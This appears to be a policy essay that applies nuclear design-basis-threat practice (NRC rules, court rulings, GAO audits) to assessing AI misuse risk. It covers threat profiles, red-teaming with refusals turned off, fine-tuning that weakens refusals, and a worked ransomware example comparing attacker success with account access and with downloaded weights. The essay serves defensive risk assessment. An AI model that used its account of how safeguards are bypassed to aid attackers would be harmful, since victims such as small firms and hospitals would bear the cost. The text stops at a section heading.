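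Suppose a developer has claimed that its model can't meaningfully help someone with technical skills but no hacking expertise intercept communications at critical infrastructure. The developer then discovers that someone is using the model for guidance in such an attack on an electricity substation. The claim looks false, so the developer has to tell a government agency within 24 hours, whether or not the attack has done any damage. The agency could help contain the attack, investigate its cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

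Ortega borrows the main features from other industries. American nuclear plants must report many faults that come nowhere near causing harm. In 2024 one plant reported that a secondary containment system, which helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to a lasting change, with the NRC stationing at least two inspectors at every plant. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led to new fire safety rules only in 1980.

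This approach is attractive for AI because the developer does much of the thinking beforehand. The OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard depends on whether an event could plausibly lead to various harms. Ortega points out that staff may not be able to judge this quickly, for example if the event involves a water treatment plant and nobody on duty knows about water treatment. Checking the event against a written claim should be easier. It also ties the review to the reason for the original decision, much as the IAEA wants officials to reconsider an excluded adversary when the reason for excluding it no longer holds.

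The proposal has gaps, most of which Ortega acknowledges. One is that it doesn't specify how much an event must weaken a claim to warrant a report. Suppose a developer is 95 per cent sure of a claim, then sees an event that is five times as likely if the claim is false. The odds that the claim is true fall from 19:1 to 3.8:1, and the developer's confidence falls to about 79 per cent, which surely warrants a report. An event only 2 per cent more likely if the claim is false would lower its confidence to 94.9 per cent. Taken literally, the definition covers that event too, but an agency that received every such report would soon stop reading them. Ortega leaves the standard of evidence to later research.

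Developers would also have a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims would mean fewer incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and require some broad claims, such as that the developer's list of risks is comprehensive. Misuse missing from that list would then count as an incident. This is a clever way to get some warning from an incomplete list, but broad claims bring back some of the vagueness the proposal was meant to remove.

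The attack on Hugging Face would probably have fallen outside the scheme, which applies only after public release. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for models they use internally, and after July 2026 the argument for requiring them to do so is strong.

Open-weight models are harder to include in the scheme. Ortega doesn't settle whether it should apply to them, but mentions that a company hosting such a model might do the reporting. That could work when attackers rent the model from a host. If they run it on their own computers, nobody would be able to notice that a claim had failed before a victim did.

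## Who sets the baseline and who answers for threats above it

Under IAEA guidance, the state is mainly responsible for attackers stronger than those it told the operator to prepare for. If twelve armed attackers came to the hypothetical plutonium store instead of the six the institute was told to prepare for, the guards might well lose, but the institute would still have met its obligations.

This protects the public only if the state chooses the level for good reasons and somebody is ready for threats above it. Critics of the 2007 American design basis threat (DBT) rule doubted both, and their lawsuit left an unusually full record of how a government sets such a level. AI developers mostly set the level themselves, and it is much less clear who is ready for threats above it.

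### What private guards can reasonably defeat

The NRC based its rule on attackers "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". Its one example of what could make an expectation unreasonable was the law on weapons. Guards at American reactors could generally carry only weapons available to civilians. Congress had recently let the NRC authorise heavier ones, but only the military and the police could use the most powerful. The NRC thought it unreasonable for its rule to assume an attack that only those weapons could stop.

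The level of the DBT therefore depends on the defenders as well as the attackers. If terrorists got better weapons and the guards did not, the danger would rise but the DBT might stay the same. The NRC also acknowledged that it could reasonably expect more of guards if they gained better means of defence.

Several commenters asked the NRC to define where the operator's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The NRC replied that a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, and that operators and government agencies should plan their responses together. It was confident that guards would still fight a force stronger than the baseline, though with a "graded reduction in effectiveness".

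The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides where a reactor operator's duty to defend against threats stops, but it can only ask others to cover the rest. It can't turn the guards into federal employees or demand troops. It also argued against both, because company staff and federal forces at one reactor could end up under separate commands in an emergency. Draft text in the NRC's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007), which also records the commissioners' votes, estimated that a federal guard force would need more than 7,000 new employees and might cost over $1 billion a year.

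### Enemy states and aircraft

Since 1967, operators of American reactors have not had to defend them against attacks by an "enemy of the United States". The NRC's predecessor adopted this exemption when people feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. A federal court upheld it in 1968, accepting that the whole nation shares the risk of an enemy attack and relies on its armed forces as the basic safeguard.

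The exemption covers foreign governments and any "other person", which led to disputes after 2001. Industry representatives argued that any stronger DBT would conflict with it, while other commenters couldn't tell whether al-Qaeda counted as an enemy under it. The NRC answered that a DBT describes what attackers can do, regardless of who they are or who sponsors them, which would leave the operator responsible for defending against a group such as six people with rifles.

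Gregory Jaczko, the only one of the five commissioners to vote against parts of the rule, still wanted the NRC to define the exempt enemies in a separate regulation. He also proposed teams of federal, state and local police, modeled on the urban search and rescue teams that respond to collapsed buildings. The police teams would train together at reactors and could defend or retake one.

The NRC left aircraft out of the DBT for much the same reason it left out missiles. Stopping an airliner in flight takes military weapons. Even if a power company had them, it would have to identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire in time, and the wreckage could hit people nearby. The agency relied on reinforced cockpit doors, air marshals and passenger screening to prevent such an attack. To limit the damage if one succeeded, it had ordered operators in 2002 to plan for losing large areas of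 a plant to fire or explosion.

About 820 of the 919 public comments favoured the "beamhenge", a screen of steel beams and cables that would stop an aircraft before it reached the reactor. The NRC rejected it, saying existing measures were enough. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan wrote that beamhenges would add "almost no additional protection at exorbitant cost". He cited NRC research in which the vast majority of aircraft strikes caused an expensive industrial accident but no release of radiation.

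### The critics' brief and the 2009 ruling

Two campaign groups, Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule, and New York State filed its own challenge. In *Brief for Petitioners Public Citizen, Inc.*, the groups' lawyers, Nelson and Rosenbaum (2007), argued that the law on weapons might explain why reactors needn't shoot down aircraft, but it can't explain a limit on the number of attackers on the ground, because a company that expects more attackers can hire more guards. They argued that only the expense could make this unreasonable, and a court had ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate.

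They also found a gap in the NRC's logic. The NRC set the DBT at the strongest attack that private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat, and concluded that the public was adequately protected. That follows if no stronger attack is reasonably likely. Otherwise, the public is protected only if somebody else can stop the reasonably likely attacks that the guards can't.

The NRC had said that other agencies shared the responsibility. Nelson and Rosenbaum replied that the NRC had given no assurance that those agencies would step in, so the rule "may leave threats against which no one is prepared to defend". They also compared relying on guards' willingness to fight a superior force to Custer's Last Stand, which they considered a poor model for nuclear security.

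The court rejected the challenge in July 2009. Judge Hall (2009), in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote that the test of what private guards can do was not new, because the NRC had applied something like it for decades. In 1994, the agency made reactors prepare for truck bombs over the industry's objection, reasoning that it was practical to build a vehicle barrier but not to stop a missile. An airliner is more like the missile, because nobody on board survives the impact and guards have no intruders to fight.

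Hall found nothing in the record to support the accusation about cost. A limit on the number of guards might reflect how hard it is to keep a private "standing army" at a power plant. Adequate protection also doesn't mean absolute protection, and an agency that relies on other agencies to deal with a risk isn't ignoring it. The NRC had also rehearsed an aircraft attack with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI in March 2006.

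All three judges accepted the test, but Judge Thomas dissented on aircraft. The NRC had said that its own studies of certain plants showed a strike was unlikely to both damage the core and release dangerous radioactivity. Thomas answered that the studies available to the court all indicated that some plants could not withstand an airliner strike. In one of them, Argonne National Laboratory warned of serious damage or even a total meltdown.

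The ruling settled whether the NRC had acted lawfully, not whether it had chosen the right level. Courts overturn an agency's technical judgment only if it is implausible or ignores something important, and the majority quoted an earlier decision that upheld the NRC's reliance on other agencies whether its conclusion was "right or wrong". The remark about a standing army is a weak answer to the critics on the number of attackers. McGaffigan had given a better one. The 64 reactor sites employed about 8,000 security officers, or roughly 25 per site on each shift, and they would fire from protected positions, so attackers would probably need to outnumber them several times over. That is plausible, but the NRC's mock attacks test sites against the DBT, so the results reveal little about how sites would fare against a larger force.

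### Industry objections and the threat analysts

The court saw only the public part of the process. GAO auditors with access to classified material had already reviewed how the NRC wrote the stronger DBT it imposed by order in April 2003, and their report, *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), found the process generally logical. Trained analysts screened intelligence reports and asked, for example, whether terrorists had used a weapon in a stable country or only in a civil war. The number of attackers in the final version matched the analysts' recommendation.

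Some other elements did not. In January 2003 the analysts sent a draft to the industry, other federal agencies and the affected states, and the Nuclear Energy Institute objected to several points on the industry's behalf:

| Element | Industry's objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | A bomb that large was unlikely, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | The analysts cut it to the size the industry proposed, and the commissioners agreed |
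| Weapons | One would make existing bullet-resistant shielding obsolete; another would cost up to $7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year | The analysts dropped several, and the commissioners removed two more |
| Violent insider | Up to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | The analysts kept it, but the commissioners let sites reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring employees |

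NRC officials told GAO that these changes came from further study of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the objections themselves. That may be true, since terrorists had rarely used vehicle bombs as large as the one in the draft. GAO found that the process created the appearance of industry influence, because the same people judged the threat and heard what it would cost to meet, but it didn't claim to have proved that the industry influenced the analysts.

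The commissioners' own changes are harder to attribute to the intelligence. Of the two weapons they removed, one had been found in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The document recording the decision gave no reason for removing them. The commissioners asked staff to study what defending against one of them would cost, and a commissioner who had wanted to keep a weapon told GAO that defending against it seemed affordable. The Department of Energy worked from similar intelligence, but its DBT for comparable sites included several weapons that the NRC's did not.

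GAO recommended that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for which threats a private force can reasonably defend against. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, and Jaczko was still asking for a public policy on the matter when he voted on the 2007 rule. The agency did change how it handled feedback. According to GAO, its threat analysts now had to give senior managers an initial assessment before helping to gather feedback, and another branch would evaluate the industry's comments first.

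A baseline like this combines an estimate of the threat with a judgment about what the defender can afford. The IAEA lets states make that judgment openly. The NRC is not allowed to consider cost, so affordability seems to have entered through the word "reasonable", where it is harder for outsiders to see. Some judgment of this kind is unavoidable because no company can prepare for everything, but recording only the result is harmful. If analysts considered an attack by ten people credible and officials set the DBT at six, the police would need to know both numbers to prepare for the difference.

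### Developers as their own regulators

An AI company fills the roles of the analysts, the industry and the commissioners. It studies how people might misuse its model, decides how much help is too much, and bears the cost if that decision delays a release. Some companies have outside experts review their work, but the company still sets the capability threshold and can change it. OpenAI stopped evaluating persuasion and Anthropic dropped its threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons without needing anyone else's permission.

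Outsiders have responded by grading the safety frameworks, including in the review that gave one developer 25 per cent for the precision of its threat modelling. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, grades companies' safety practices more broadly. Its highest overall grade in July 2025 was Anthropic's C+.

Grades like these put some pressure on companies that care about their reputation. But they mostly measure how clear and complete a policy is, and a company could describe a threshold in detail and still set it much too high. A reviewer who thinks a threshold is too high can publish a low grade but can't order the company to lower it, whereas the NRC can order a reactor's operator to hire more guards.

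### What the laws fix and what they leave open

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

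Developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code specifies four of the harms they must assess, but each developer chooses the attackers that its security measures should stop. Each developer also defines its own tiers of risk, decides which tier is acceptable and explains why. The Commission can question the explanation, but the Code sets no level of acceptable risk to compare the developer's choice with.

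California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, protect unreleased weights and respond to serious incidents. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation.

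SB 53 does set a threshold for harm. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a CBRN weapon created with expert-level help from a model. This resembles the first step in writing a DBT, when officials define which consequences are unacceptable. But the law omits the later steps, since it doesn't specify who might cause a catastrophe or how likely one must be before a developer has to act.

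| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that developers must consider | Four named, others open | Named kinds of catastrophe |
| Minimum size of harm | No figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |
| Attacker that safeguards must stop | Developer's choice | Not specified |
| Acceptable probability of harm | Developer's choice | Not specified |
| Capability thresholds | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |

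The federal government required more of developers in 2024 than it did a year later. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed a centre within NIST to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. In December 2025, another order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. None of these documents describes an attacker that developers must be able to stop or sets a level of risk that they must not exceed.

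### Four ways to govern AI security

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, drew on RAND's study of seven American security regimes to design four alternatives for AI. They found that the regimes worked less well when any of four elements was weak: an institution with authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties.

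Their strictest option is closest to nuclear regulation. Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department with power over every developer of a high-risk model. A developer would register its model, assess it, receive a risk tier and submit a security plan for approval. Inspectors would visit, government hackers would try to break in, and the institute could suspend a company's operations. The requirements would include protection against foreign states, so the developer would lose at least some of its control over which attackers to defend against.

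Under a second option, only companies that met security standards could sell AI to federal agencies, much as cloud providers already need federal authorisation. Under another, an industry consortium would certify its members, with outside auditors and a public register. The mildest option has no compulsory standards. The government would share intelligence with developers and help them vet staff and test their defences, but each company would decide what to do.

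Mitch and colleagues rate the options roughly as follows:

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments, and Mitch and colleagues don't say which option is best. They think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous AI is likely to become and whether market incentives are enough to control the danger. Someone who expects a catastrophe should prefer the first option, and someone who expects ordinary software problems could reasonably settle for the last.

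The options overlap more than the table suggests. A company can't work out by itself what a foreign intelligence service can do, so even the strictest regime would need the intelligence sharing that appears in the mildest. A certification consortium that wants members has a reason to set a low baseline, and the companies that most need to improve can stay out. Federal purchasing requirements have little effect on a company that doesn't sell to the government.

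All four options mainly address the developer's security. A regulator could use the same registration, tiers and inspections to address misuse by customers, but it would need a different kind of requirement.

### When misuse gets past the developer

Guards who are losing a fight at a nuclear site can call for help from responders who know where to go. A criminal who gets past a model's safeguards carries out the attack somewhere else, perhaps at a hospital or a water company that has never dealt with the model's developer. The hospital may have a legal duty to protect patients' records, but nobody has given it a DBT or the money to meet one. The United States also has far more of these places to defend, with about 6,000 hospitals and 50,000 community water systems, compared with 64 reactor sites in 2007.

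People who get past a model's safeguards also needn't be unusually capable. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with extortion software and its safeguards stop 99 per cent of them. The other ten may just have been lucky or persistent, and each can attack many victims. The state plans for a rare force stronger than the DBT at a nuclear site, but with AI, somebody has to deal with a regular trickle of ordinary criminals even when the developer has done everything its framework promised.

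Several groups already do part of this work. Software makers fix flaws, police pursue gangs, and government cybersecurity agencies publish warnings. For biological threats, companies that sell DNA can screen orders, and health authorities can look for outbreaks. But none has agreed to take over where a particular developer's safeguards fail, and most don't know where that is. Lackner and Kara expected the nuclear side to do most of the work of protecting nuclear sites from AI-assisted attackers. A reactor has armed guards and a regulator to help with that work, but a small hospital may have only one person who looks after its computers.

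The NRC also left the serious threat of an aircraft attack to others, but it said which agencies would try to prevent one, ordered operators to limit the damage, and rehearsed with some of the agencies it relied on. McGaffigan also described an agreement with the North American air defence command to warn a reactor as soon as a diverted aircraft might threaten it, so staff could put the plant in its safest state before any impact. An AI developer that detects a customer attacking a hospital could have a similar agreement with a government agency that knows whom to call at the hospital. The agreement would cost much less than a beamhenge. However, victims of an attack using a downloaded open-weight model would still get no warning.

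### The case for a regulator's baseline, and against it

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects to developers setting the level at all. In a 2025 paper on AI in national security, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued that a society should decide democratically how much risk to human life it accepts. They pointed to nuclear power and defence, where society accepted risk thresholds before safety assessments came to rely on them. In AI, they wrote, companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the decision and replaced established safety methods with loosely defined ones of their own. They think talk of an arms race and speculative existential risks has helped justify lower standards, particularly for military uses.

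Part of this criticism is clearly right. A capability threshold identifies an ability that worries the developer, but unlike a risk threshold, it doesn't state how much chance of harm is acceptable. In nuclear safety, by contrast, the NRC has had the goal since 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living nearby already face. An outsider could not check a developer's promise of "adequate safeguards" in the same way.

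The comparison is weaker for deliberate attacks, because the 0.1 per cent goal concerns accidents and the DBT contains no equivalent figure. The DBT was not especially democratic either, since the industry saw the restricted details and the public did not. The rest of Khlaaf and West's argument does not depend on their dismissal of existential risk. Someone who takes that risk seriously has, if anything, a stronger reason not to let the companies set the threshold.

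GAO's findings support a baseline set by a regulator, even though they concern a regulator's mistakes. The NRC could separate its threat analysts from the people who heard the industry's objections. A company can create separate teams too, but they all answer to the same chief executive. With a common baseline, a developer that delayed a release to meet it would also lose less ground to competitors, since they would have to meet it as well. And if the regulator published the baseline, hospitals and the agencies that help them could see what they still had to prepare for.

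The usual objection is that a regulator knows less about the models than the people who build them and might be as slow as the NRC was after 2001. An AI regulator would need to act by order, revise often, and employ staff who could earn far more at the companies they regulate. Mitch and colleagues add that overly strict requirements could shut out small firms and weaken American competitiveness.

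Some people also worry that companies would do no more than a legal minimum required. The evidence from reactors is mildly reassuring. One of the four sites GAO visited had installed intrusion detectors that the NRC didn't require, and three had more security officers on duty than the minimum. But a reactor's owner would lose a very expensive plant in a successful attack. A developer whose model helps someone attack a hospital may suffer some damage to its reputation and perhaps lose a lawsuit, so it has less reason to exceed the minimum unless the law makes it liable for more of the damage.

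A more serious limit is that a national baseline binds only developers within reach of that country's law. The NRC can license every commercial reactor in the United States, but an American AI regulator would find it much harder to stop people from downloading a model that a foreign company released under weaker rules.

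## Writing down adversary assumptions for AI assessments

Any baseline needs a written description of the attackers it covers, whoever sets it. Developers and outside testers can write this description without waiting for a law. It is also the easiest part of a design basis threat (DBT) to reuse, because it depends less than the rest on having a site to protect.

### A statement for a category of models

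Officials tailor a DBT to one facility, but a model's abilities aren't tied to a particular facility. A representative threat statement seems closer to what AI assessors need because it covers a category. The IAEA lets a state write several of these statements, for example for different materials, for theft and for sabotage, or for computer systems that hackers are likely to attack. AI assessors could similarly write one for models that can find unknown software flaws and another for models that can troubleshoot laboratory work. Each statement would apply to every developer with such a model.

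The IAEA's advice seems to count against this, since it favours using a DBT when an attack could have severe consequences or when officials know too little about the threat. Both conditions hold for the harms AI developers worry about most.

The point about severity is hard to apply to AI. A DBT gives greater assurance largely because the operator can fit its protection to the site. Officials who insisted on a DBT for a hacking ability that exists in several companies' models and on thousands of private computers would have no site to tailor it to, because such an ability has no equivalent of a fence or a vault.

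The point about uncertainty is a better objection. Most representative threat statements come from a less rigorous process, which AI assessors shouldn't copy. When assessors write a statement about a whole category, they can still consult intelligence services and record why they left an adversary out.

They would also have to share it more widely than a nuclear regulator does, because AI developers run most of the tests on their own models and need to know which adversaries to simulate. An AI version should therefore follow the representative threat statement in what it covers, and the DBT in how carefully it is written and who sees it.

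### What to write down

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. A profile covers the malicious task, the people who might attempt it, how they might use the model, and how this would cause harm. Someone who has to recruit testers and set up their computers needs more detail:

| Field | What to specify |
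|---|---|
| Actor | Who they are, how many, and what they want to do |
| Skill | What they can already do without help |
| Money | Their total budget, including the cost of running the model |
| Time | How long they will keep trying |
| Access | Public service, fine-tuning or weights, and how many accounts |
| Other tools | Software, websites and other AI models they can use |
| Safeguards | Which ones the assessors leave on |
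| Comparison | What the same people could do without this model |
| Excluded actors | Who is left out, and why |

Developers should consider an adversary's skill and motive separately. NIST suggests grouping hackers by both, as network defenders already do. Some groups find new flaws, while others rely on ready-made tools. A state that wants to spy will use an ability differently from a gang that wants a ransom, so if both could use it, the developer should write a profile for each.

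Money and time affect how often attackers can try. A hacker testing an attack on their own computer can fail a hundred times unnoticed, whereas one failure against a closely watched network may end the operation. A model can also save attackers time. In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes 20 per cent of an operation, so the attackers could carry out 25 per cent more operations in the same period (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). NIST adds that the real increase could be smaller, because the additional targets may be harder, or larger, because cheaper attacks may attract more people.

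Access ranges from typing questions into a public website to holding the model's weights. Fine-tuning falls between the two, since the customer trains the model further on their own examples while it stays on the developer's servers. This training can make the model refuse less often. NIST recommends finding the lowest level of access at which a red team (a group that plays the attackers) can achieve its goal.

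### An example: two extortionists

Here is a statement for an invented pair of criminals. All the figures are made up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | Two people who have committed online fraud and want to lock a small accountancy firm's files for ransom |
| Skill | Can use ready-made software but can't write their own |
| Money | $5,000, enough for 100 attempts at $50 each |
| Time | Three months of evenings |
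| Access | One account on the public service |
| Other tools | Search engines and free hacking software, but no other capable AI model |
| Safeguards | Refusals off, because the pair may find a way round them; account monitoring on |
| Comparison | Without the model, a 10 per cent chance of getting into at least one firm |
| Excluded actors | Professional gangs, because they can already do this; states, because they have little interest in such firms unless a client is important |

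Suppose tests show that an attempt with the model succeeds 2 per cent of the time. After each failure, there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer notices and closes the account. The chance that an attempt neither succeeds nor costs the pair their account is 0.98 × 0.90, and in that case they can simply try again. Their chance of getting into a firm before they lose the account is therefore

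0.02 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 0.17

The model raises their chance from 10 to 17 per cent. A developer might reasonably accept that increase, particularly if accountants also find the model useful.

Now change the access field from one account to downloaded weights. The account monitoring disappears too, since the pair no longer has an account for the developer to close. They can make all 100 attempts, and their chance of at least one success becomes

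1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The people, budget and model are the same as before, but the increase is now from 10 to 87 per cent. The same test results could justify both offering the model as a service and keeping its weights private.

Smaller changes matter too. With three accounts instead of one, the pair's chance of success on the public service would be about 43 per cent, so a statement that specified only "public service" would omit the number of accounts, which is one of the most important assumptions. With the weights but only $500, they could make ten attempts and would have an 18 per cent chance, about the same as the better-funded pair with one account on the public service.

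The least realistic entry is the one for other tools. By late 2026 the pair could download a fairly capable model from someone else. If that gave them an 80 per cent chance of success, publishing the new model's weights would raise it only to 87 per cent. The release would then add little, but the accountants would be at serious risk either way, so it is better to report both figures than only the difference between them.

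### Applying the IAEA's rules

Testing an AI model with its refusals and filters off is a close equivalent of the IAEA's rule that officials should ignore existing security measures.

Anthropic's results from June 2026 show how much an assessment can depend on whether the attacker is assumed to get past the safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it says are the same underlying model. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its filters detect hacking requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. Someone who tested only Fable 5 would have learned that the filters worked, but very little about what an attacker could do if they failed.

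The rule is harder to apply to defences that the developer doesn't control. NIST advises developers to take account of existing barriers, such as limits on access to dangerous materials. This is sensible for estimating how much harm is likely, but others may weaken the barriers or fail to maintain them. CSIS reports that a revised US government framework for screening synthetic DNA orders was due in August 2025 and remained unfinished a year later. A developer whose biological risk estimate depends on such screening should write that down and also estimate the risk without it.

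The IAEA requires an adversary's attributes to form a credible combination, which is a good reason not to test only the worst imaginable user. That user might have an intelligence agency's budget and a first-year student's knowledge. A test might show that a model gives this person a large uplift, but such a person probably doesn't exist, because a real agency would spend some of its budget on experts, who need the model less.

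AI makes some otherwise unlikely attackers credible, such as one person attacking many organisations at once. A popular service also has so many users that a few of them will be very unusual. Assessors therefore have to keep checking their idea of a credible attacker against real cases.

NIST suggests giving red teams extra access, or dividing a hard task into easier pieces, when they have fewer resources than the attacker they represent. This follows the same rule, because it changes the test but not the assumed attacker. Testers who have one week can stand in for criminals who have three months if they get a head start, though somebody has to judge how big the head start should be.

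Developers could learn most from the rule about recording exclusions. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) observes that safety frameworks generally have no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced hackers, although these hackers may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that they may get less immediate value from AI and pay more attention to international norms.

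The IAEA is wary of excluding a group for the second reason, an apparent lack of motive. The first reason has looked weaker since Anthropic reported on the espionage operation it connects with Midnight Blizzard, and the IAEA would want officials to reconsider an excluded group after such a report.

### Current guidance and thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to state which vulnerabilities and attacker intentions they are considering, what tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and how capable different attackers are. Its members follow this advice unevenly in their thresholds for hacking.

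Amazon's threshold is among the clearest. It describes an attacker with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking and compares the model's help with other publicly available research and tools. Meta instead describes the target, a company network with up-to-date software and multifactor authentication. Microsoft has four levels and, unlike most of the others, mentions expert attackers with ample resources at the highest level. Google's threshold refers to enough uplift to cause additional harm "at severe scale", which leaves nearly every field unspecified. None of the thresholds in the Frontier Model Forum's list specifies an attacker's budget in dollars or how long the attacker would keep trying.

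The Forum also points out that words such as "significant" and "meaningful" leave each developer to decide how much uplift is required. In the example above, one company could call a rise from 10 to 17 per cent significant and another could dismiss it, and both would be following their frameworks.

NIST's guidance comes closer to a full list of fields. For every red-team exercise, NIST asks developers to document the goal, the team's expertise, and the resources, access and time available. But the guidance is voluntary and appears to be unfinished. The latest version is the second public draft, from January 2025.

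### Two system cards compared

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards. The table compares how Anthropic and OpenAI worded their main findings on hacking for two models released in 2026. The entries on access also draw on news reports.

| Field | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | None; the finding concerns the model's test scores | None; the model works without a person guiding each step |
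| Other tools | Fallback to an older model for Fable 5; attacker's tools not part of the finding | "The right tools and access" |
| Access | Fable 5 open to the public | Defensive tasks at launch, more for trusted users later |
| Safeguards | Results with them off and on | Ability stated separately from protections |
| Comparison | Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | OpenAI's Critical threshold |

Anthropic's comparison is most useful for assessing safeguards, because it shows the same model with and without them. It is less useful for estimating uplift. Mythos 5 scored only modestly above Mythos Preview, but those scores don't show how much either model would help the two extortionists. The comparison is more relevant to access. SC Media reports that about 200 organisations could use the earlier Mythos model, whereas anyone can use Fable 5, with hacking requests blocked or sent to a weaker model.

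Anthropic describes actors more clearly when it writes about weapons. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gave limited chemical and biological uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability, but was uncertain how much it might speed up people who already had expertise. Readers can therefore tell which group the reassurance covers.

OpenAI (2026) reported in its card that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them. One way for a model to meet the Critical threshold is to carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

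That wording understandably leaves out the attacker. If a model can do the whole attack, anyone who can describe the goal has enough skill, so the skill field hardly matters and access, money and safeguards matter more. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch OpenAI allowed tasks such as secure code review and blocked the creation of exploits, and that it planned to allow trusted users more. "The right tools and access" could mean a free code editor or a large computing budget, which is too vague for a reader to judge how well those limits work.

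Descriptions of individual tests can fill in more fields. But many readers will see only the main finding, so it should at least identify the attacker and the comparison.

Safeguards also change between versions. Anthropic designed the Fable 5.1 safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as those on Fable 5, but it now allows some kinds of vulnerability discovery. A statement of assumptions therefore needs a date and a model version, or people may apply an old result to a service that has since become more permissive.

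### How a safety case uses the assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries already use them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows what a safety case for hacking risk could look like. It divides a broad claim, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", into narrower claims until evidence can support each one.

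Goemans and colleagues start with risk models, each consisting of an actor, a way of causing harm and a target. In one of their examples, a technical non-expert uses AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer chooses test tasks that require similar skills and measures whether the model lifts the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer also has to argue that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the tests drew out what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues call reasons the argument might fail "defeaters", and want developers to write them down.

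For the two extortionists, part of a safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt with the model succeeds 2 per cent of the time | Trials on a copy of a firm's network | Real criminals persist longer than the testers |
| The developer notices 10 per cent of failures | Staged attacks on the live service | The pair learns to make its requests look ordinary |
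| The pair has only one account | Identity and payment checks | Criminals sell stolen accounts |
| Without the model, the pair has a 10 per cent chance | Trials without the model | Someone releases a capable open-weight model |

The third defeater is realistic because the activist who attacked European political parties in 2026 used access stolen from paying customers. If the claim about accounts fails, the 17 per cent estimate fails too. Because the assumptions are written down, the developer can see which part of the argument to reconsider.

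Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. If a model can't help with a basic attack, they reason, it probably can't help with a harder one. This approach saves a lot of testing when one attack is an easier version of another. It works less well across different actors, because an expert may need help with one difficult step that never comes up in a beginner's attack.

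In their template, the developer argues from inability, meaning that the model couldn't do serious harm even with no safeguards. That was reasonable in 2024, but it no longer works for hacking with a model like Astra, which OpenAI has found to have critical abilities. The developer must instead argue that its safeguards will control those abilities, which requires more assumptions about how persistent attackers are and how many accounts they can get.

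Goemans and colleagues also treat new kinds of attack separately, because nobody can write a complete set of risk models for them. For these attacks, they want evidence that the developer will monitor the model's use, revise the safety case and respond effectively. They note that developers need more foresight for an open-weight model.

They avoid numerical limits on risk because they think such figures would make the methods look more rigorous than they are. The same criticism applies to the percentages in the extortion example, which real assessors would struggle to estimate. Rough figures can still help identify which assumption matters most, as long as nobody treats 17 per cent as a measurement.

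### False assurance and tests that fit too well

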